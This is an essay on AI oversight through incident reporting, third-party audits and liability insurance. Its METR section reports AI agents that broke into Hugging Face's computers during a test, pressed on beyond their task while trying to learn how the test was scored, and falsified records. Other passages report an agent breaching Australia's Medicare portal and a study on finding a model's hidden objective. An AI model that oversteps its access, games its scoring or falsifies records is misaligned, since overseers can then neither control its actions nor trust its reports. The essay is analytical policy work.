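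These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they are postponed to the same dates. Until December 2027, anyone who defends a European hiring tool by saying that regulators are watching is relying on rules that do not yet apply to it.

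A different provision, Article 55, has since August 2025 required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Many of them have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

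### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

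For at least two months, then, the government could not judge the incident, check whether the agent had taken anything, warn other agencies, demand a correction or ask OpenAI to restrict similar agents. Luckily, the damage was small, but that doesn't show the delay was safe, because officials would have been just as unaware of a worse breach.

Australian law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a data breach. That works when a hospital loses its own records, but an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer, its developer may be the only party with a record of what happened. A useful reporting rule would therefore have to require the developer to notify both the computer's owner and a regulator.

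### What US law requires

No general federal law requires a company to report errors made by its AI. The main duties are industry-specific, such as reporting crashes to NHTSA and injuries to the FDA. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and none of the bills on advanced AI before Congress in early December had become law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the broadest state law in force. Since January 2026 it has required developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

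The definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach like the one in Australia, which had minor direct effects and injured no one, would probably not qualify. Wrong medical answers from a chatbot generally would not qualify either, regardless of how many there were.

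New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

### Failures to detect and failures to correct

NHTSA can order a recall and fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for withholding information, but it learned about the school buses from the news. California's emergency office, by contrast, will receive reports directly from developers, but it cannot make a developer repair or withdraw a model. The state's fines are for breaking the rules on transparency and reporting.

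More reporting would have helped in the Medicare case and would help with medical software, where the authorities lacked evidence. It would have helped much less in Austin after November 2025. NHTSA already had the district's letter by then, and within weeks it also had a recall report that explained the fault, while the district kept announcing new violations. Almost a year passed between the date of the remedy and the query into whether it had worked. NHTSA could have shortened that time by attaching a condition to the recall. For example, it could have asked Waymo to report each month how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed, and agreed in advance how many violations would keep the cars off bus routes at school times.

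The federal government can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October. But Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. They let officials stop a model, but they set no standard for how often a model may be wrong or what its developer must correct before it can return.

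## The argument that auditors will check

A regulator that lacks a standard, or the expertise to apply one, can require an audit. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria. Unlike customers and accident investigators, an auditor can look inside a company before anyone is hurt. People who rely on this argument say nobody else needs to inspect an AI system if a competent outsider already has.

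They can point to finance, where publicly traded American companies must have an outside firm audit their accounts. This lets investors buy shares in a business without seeing its books. Most private companies have no such duty, but the economist Michael Minnis found in 2011 that those with audited accounts paid lower interest on their debt, which suggests that lenders found the audits informative.

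Product safety is a similar case. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods since the 1890s, and its inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that the goods being made match the sample that passed. The IIHS generally buys the cars for its crash tests from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send it a specially strengthened one.

Finance also shows how audits fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set up a public body to inspect the auditors. In 2023 that body found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their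 opinion in 46% of the audits it examined. It deliberately picks risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Financial audits are the best-established kind, and they work as well as they do partly because a public body inspects the auditors.

### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can test a system's outputs, examine the model that produces them, or look at how the company builds and monitors it. Each requires more cooperation from the company than the one before.

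Auditors may not need permission to test a system's outputs. The ProPublica journalists who examined COMPAS used public records. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis programs and found that they misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to about 17%. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Publicity was enough to make the companies named in the first test reduce errors that outsiders could measure.

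Outputs can mislead, however, if the system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers discovered the excess pollution when they tested the cars on ordinary roads.

Access to the model lets an auditor look for behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access can miss a hidden objective, though four teams are a small sample and the experiment does not separate the effect of having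 the weights from that of having the training data.

Auditing a company's processes means reading its records and talking to its staff, which is the only way to learn whether it investigates warnings or overrules its own testers. Such an audit can also become an inspection of paperwork. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the silicone.

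### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the usual system. For the other they changed several things:

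- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements (back-checks).
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. At least 52% of plants therefore broke the limit and still passed, and the false readings clustered just below the limit.

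Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change cannot have come from choosing more honest auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

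The experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they work well together. A dishonest report does not pay if:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from the false report

Suppose a client is worth $10,000 to an auditor over several years, and back-checks catch one false report in five. The auditor then has a financial reason to be honest only if being caught would cost more than $50,000. Randomly assigning auditors reduces the gain from a false report, because a plant cannot reward a favorable report by hiring the same auditor again. When the gain is small, occasional back-checks and modest penalties are enough to deter false reports.

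Gujarat's audits had two advantages that many AI audits lack. The law limited how much smoke a plant could emit, and there was an agreed way to measure it. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report had consequences. Without that power, truthful auditors might have improved the data without reducing the smoke.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

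New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of AI. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software.

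The auditor's main job is to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 15% ÷ 20%, or 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has still complied with it.

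The ratio also doesn't measure errors. A program that rejected applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1, however many good candidates it turned away. The law doesn't require the auditor to look at age or disability. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If one company's version selects men twice as often as women and another's does the opposite, the pooled ratio can be 1.

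The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the seller. But the employer or the seller still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Few employers have posted an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to count. Employers decide this privately, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because rejected applicants could use the published figure in a discrimination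 suit.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% of them did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

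Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants learn about the software mainly from the notice, and an employer that ignores the law will not send one. The fines are small for a large company, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. But each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a department that looked for missing audits could still impose large fines in total.

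### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Nobody requires audits of this kind for the most advanced general-purpose models, so outsiders see what the developers agree to show them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the summer of 2026 it went further and let outsiders investigate a serious failure.

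In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

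The investigators had good access in several respects. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set.

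They then tested whether the fuller set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check was sensible, but it could not reveal messages missing from the collection itself, which also came from OpenAI.

This evidence let METR establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete by the intended method. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they often went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

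The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited what they could judge. It set seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. None covered whether OpenAI had taken enough care. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced such behaviour and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded earlier misconduct during training and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using.

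Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 37-page account of its own on the same day. METR's team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models and used them for much of the reading. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators warn that its analysis was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

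An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR concedes that it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An organisation that needs another invitation has some of the same incentive as an auditor in Gujarat who needed the client next year. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the remedy is a right of access that does not depend on developers' goodwill.

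A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which decides for itself what to investigate and can subpoena evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

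Even members of Congress have found it hard to get the evidence. Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not released the logs he requested. The public therefore has to rely on METR's reading of the transcripts.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor also needs employees willing to talk. About five weeks after METR's report appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it.

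OpenAI said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

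The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had done so. The letter says that the company was still writing the rules for such investigations while this one was under way, and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

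Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting, and did not involve auditors. She says that she asked the IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that they didn't, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

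Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can be both a committed safety researcher and careless with documents. But whoever is right, employees will tell auditors less if they believe that a conversation with one could end their careers and do not know which conversations are allowed. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside organisations, which would protect the company's secrets as well as its employees.

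Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is accurate for a failure that stays inside a developer's own computers, but slightly overstated for the July attack, because the victim, Hugging Face, published its own timeline.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

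The access is narrower than OpenAI had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read staff's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

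Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That provision is valuable because it lets Apollo at least tell readers that something is missing.

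METR's new assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which gives it more freedom than it had in July and August. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to contract work, and also welcomes the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

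### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

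The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
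| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

Each company chooses its own auditor and pays it, unless the auditor declines payment, as METR does. The published commitments contain no common standard. Each company sets its own internal minimum standards, so a company with easy standards could pass while a stricter one fails. These standards are due a month after the company hires its auditor, so the auditor could start work before there is anything to audit against. The commitments also set no deadline for finishing an audit.

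The accord may still be useful as a first step. Every signatory will have to find an auditor and negotiate access, and the contracts will show what is practical. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the framework into binding rules.

### What separates a check from a formality

The audits differ most in who controls them and what happens afterwards:

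| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Standard | Who checks the auditor | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | Legal limits | Hardly anyone | The regulator can close the plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Legal limits | Independent technicians | The regulator can close the plant |
| New York hiring tools | The employer or seller | A ratio with no pass mark | Nobody routinely | Nothing automatic |
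| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Seven agreed questions | Nobody | Nothing automatic |
| White House Accord | The company | The company's own | Not specified | A board committee reviews compliance |

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest reason not to let companies choose their auditors or pay them directly. A random draw among four qualified organisations is enough to stop a company from rewarding the most lenient, so it could work for advanced AI despite the usual objection that only a few organisations have the skills. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and an official body could assign the auditors and set the scope of the audits. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the smoke readings.

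Writing the standard is harder. Gujarat had an agreed limit for smoke, but there is none for how often an AI agent may ignore its instructions. An auditor can still test a specific promise, such as that a monitoring system catches 99% of attempts to disable it, if the company must make the promise before the audit and someone else decides whether 99% is enough. In New York the measurement was easy but there was no pass mark, which a legislature could have added in one sentence.

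Companies also object that full access would expose trade secrets. But financial auditors routinely handle secrets under a duty of confidentiality, and Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator rather than to the public. An AI auditor could likewise give its full findings to an authority that can halt the system, and publish a summary that the company cannot edit.

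## The argument that insurers will price the risk

An auditor who misses a fault may lose a client, but an insurer who misses one has to pay for the harm. Companies buy liability insurance to cover what they owe to people they injure, and an insurer that expects more injuries charges more. A careless company therefore pays for its carelessness every year, even before it has hurt anyone, and no official has to write a rule. An insurer sets the price roughly like this:

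premium = claim frequency × average claim + loading

An insurer sets a premium by adding a loading to expected claims, to cover its expenses, its profit and a margin for bad years. Suppose a clinic that uses diagnostic software has a 2% chance of a claim each year, and the average claim is $100,000. Expected claims are $2,000 a year, so with a loading of $500 the clinic pays $2,500. If having a doctor check every doubtful result would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $1,000. For the full discount, a clinic that can arrange the checks for $600 a year will do so.

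### How insurers can act as regulators

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, made the best-known case for insurance as a substitute for government regulation. They argue that insurers often have better information than officials and, unlike officials, lose money when they misjudge a risk. Their condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how insurers influence their customers:

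- They reward care with lower premiums. Car insurers often gave 20% off to owners who fitted a Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car.
- They attach conditions, and can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.
- They inspect. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill site handles its waste.
- They pool data through shared bureaus, so a small insurer can learn from claims against other insurers' customers.

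Some direct evidence supports this argument. Workplace injuries fell, especially at larger firms, when insurers based employers' premiums on their past claims. Small firms have so few accidents that their records mostly reflect luck rather than how careful they are.

The main objection is moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each claim. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who study insurance, argued in 2022 that most of what looks like private regulation by insurers only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. Suppose the clinic would have a 2% chance of a claim without insurance. Being insured makes it careless and raises the chance to 3%, and the insurer's inspections then lower it to 2.5%. Patients are still more likely to be harmed than if the clinic had no insurance.

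Trout (2025) accepts that test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems. Trout concludes that insurers can do little to reduce harm from small product faults, because customers and courts already put pressure on the seller, but can do more about catastrophes that harm outsiders, a risk companies tend to ignore.

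Insurers also price the claims they expect, which can differ greatly from the harm done. As Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI, insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law first makes them liable. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software wrongly rejected her will not sue, so the employer's insurer has no claim to price.

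Insurers have mixed motives even when they price risk well. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that each insurer wants its own customers to be careful, but insurers as a group need risk to persist. If every clinic halved its expected claims and insurers still added a quarter of expected claims to each premium, that loading would fall from $500 to $250 per policy.

### Insurance claims against Waymo

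The best evidence again comes from driving. In 2024 Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives their counts as nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These were 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

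The researchers also compared Waymo with people driving the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver assistance. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to Waymo (2024). Working backwards from the percentages gives the number of claims to expect over the same distance:

| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| People in the latest cars | about 64 | about 20 |
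| People in all cars | about 75 | about 25 |

This largely answers Koopman and Widen's worry about a risk subsidy, at least for Waymo. Human drivers of newer cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than human drivers overall, so better equipment alone cannot explain Waymo's reduction of about 90%.

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If 25 is the right number to expect, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Claims, like counts of at-fault crashes, also depend on fault, so they cannot replace total crash rates. Waymo's cars had about 0.43 claims per million miles, compared with 5.4 crashes per million miles in more recent federal reports.

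If claims against Waymo cost the same on average as claims against other drivers, its expected claim costs per mile would be about a tenth of theirs. That saving is the reward for care that proponents of the argument expect. It is possible because driving produces many claims, people usually know when a car has hit them, and insurers have a century of records for comparison.

### Pricing driverless cars in a new city

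An insurer has to quote a price before the cars arrive in a new city. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, handle thin records by blending them with a wider average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

The credibility weight, Z, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a city's record becomes more informative. Jang applied this weighting to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, and the average across four cities was 5.59. Even after nearly 47 million miles, Phoenix's own record had a weight of only 0.46, so the estimate that blended it with the average was 4.37. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles over far fewer miles, and its record had a weight of 0.12.

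For cities without a record, Jang trained a model to measure how closely their roads, population and past crashes resemble those of cities where Waymo already drives. Boston was most like San Francisco, and Denver was most like Austin. The crash rate estimates were still extremely uncertain. For Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range.

The central estimates for the new cities, 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, also look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.90. Jang's formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version, which in the fitted model multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. Including it would raise the estimates to roughly four to seven, in line with the existing cities. An insurer that used the published figures could charge far too little.

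Jang's figures cover crashes, but an insurer would also need the number and size of the resulting claims to set a real premium. Software updates make pricing harder because a new release can quickly change a whole fleet, as the school bus fault showed. An insurer that doesn't know the risk will either add a large margin to the premium or refuse to quote, and both penalise a careful company for being new.

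### One fault shared by thousands of policies

Ordinary insurance works because losses at different customers are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics like the one above. Each year it collects $25 million in premiums and expects 200 claims totaling $20 million. Claims would exceed $25 million by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand.

Now suppose that all the clinics use the same model, and that the 2% risk comes from a single fault that would affect them all at once. Each clinic still has a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim, so the formula gives the same $2,500 premium. But in a typical 50 years, the insurer would have 49 years without claims and one year with 10,000 claims, costing $1 billion, or 40 times its annual premiums. Selling more of these policies would increase the loss.

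The insurer would have to keep about $1 billion available to survive that year. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the cost is $100 million a year, or $10,000 per clinic, which raises the premium from $2,500 to about $12,500. Few clinics would pay that much to cover an expected loss of $2,000.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". One error can also multiply within a single hospital group. *AI's fatal flaw that can destroy lives, businesses and insurance firms* (Wood, 2026) quotes Eric Lowenstein, who runs an Australian medical insurance agency, warning that AI could repeat an error across thousands of patients, "often invisibly for months". He now wants insurers to ask clients first whether they know which AI tools they use and where. He said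 most cannot fully answer.

### AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Lawyers at Fenwick give the example of a cyber policy that might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, though no one had agreed that it should. Insurers call this "silent" cover and had usually charged nothing for it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which most businesses buy to cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes Verisk's aim of letting insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

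| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot, but a court may have to decide whether a hiring tool's score is a "response".

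The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a company could then lose its cover because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

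Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG has filed one but said it had no plans to apply it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees insurers "moving very quickly", while according to Insurance News, this year's renewals should give the first real sign of how many will use the forms. Other policies still cover some AI errors, such as employment dispute policies, which can generally insure a company against discrimination claims over its hiring software.

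### How to read an exclusion

The new AI exclusions in insurance policies are weak evidence that any particular system is dangerous, because they apply equally to carefully and carelessly tested systems. The broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", so the exclusions mainly show that insurers cannot estimate the risk. By contrast, if fire insurers refuse to cover a building, its owner should probably worry about fire, because the insurers have usually inspected the building.

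An exclusion also leaves a company uninsured for the errors it covers, and the effect depends on how much money the company has. A rich company pays for those errors itself, so it has no moral hazard and a strong reason to be careful. But if a small firm has $50,000 and its chatbot gives advice that causes a $300,000 injury, $250,000 of the victim's loss is uncompensated, and the firm had little reason to guard against losses beyond what it could pay.

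Insurers could have much more influence by offering cover on conditions. Tech Policy Press hopes the exclusions are a step towards this, since nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, a standard precaution. Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about AI becoming uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. This is consistent with Abraham's doubt that insurance will make AI safer, because insurance can pay victims without preventing harm.

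### Specialist AI cover

A small market for AI insurance already exists. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This is the closest thing yet to pricing an error rate. It works best where someone can measure errors regularly. The payout goes to the insured company, which may not owe anything to the people harmed.

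AIUC only insures customers who meet its own standard for AI agents, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledged that such checks could "devolve into box-ticking exercises". AIUC has a reason to prevent that if claims reduce its profits, but it also needs customers to pass so that it can sell them cover.

The available cover is modest. According to CSIS, AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer and Armilla, another specialist, up to $25 million. An add-on from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

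Customers who cannot get insurance usually cannot recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions for some copyright claims. A firm that pays $2,400 a year and loses $200,000 because of a wrong answer could recover at most $2,400.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance shows what may happen once a market for AI cover has grown. It began in the late 1990s with small, narrow policies. Insurers then removed digital losses from ordinary policies, much as they are now doing with AI, and by the late 2010s they were selling separate cover worth billions of dollars a year.

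Cyber insurance had a disappointing effect on security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record for lessons about AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (a shorter version of their argument appears in Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). As CSIS summarises their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

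Multi-factor authentication is a partial exception, which suggests that insurers can enforce a precaution when a company either has it or doesn't and they can ask about it in one question. Even then, insurers often check the answer only after an attack. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's policy after a ransomware attack, saying the customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The threat of cancellation discourages false answers, but cancelling a policy after an attack leaves the loss uninsured.

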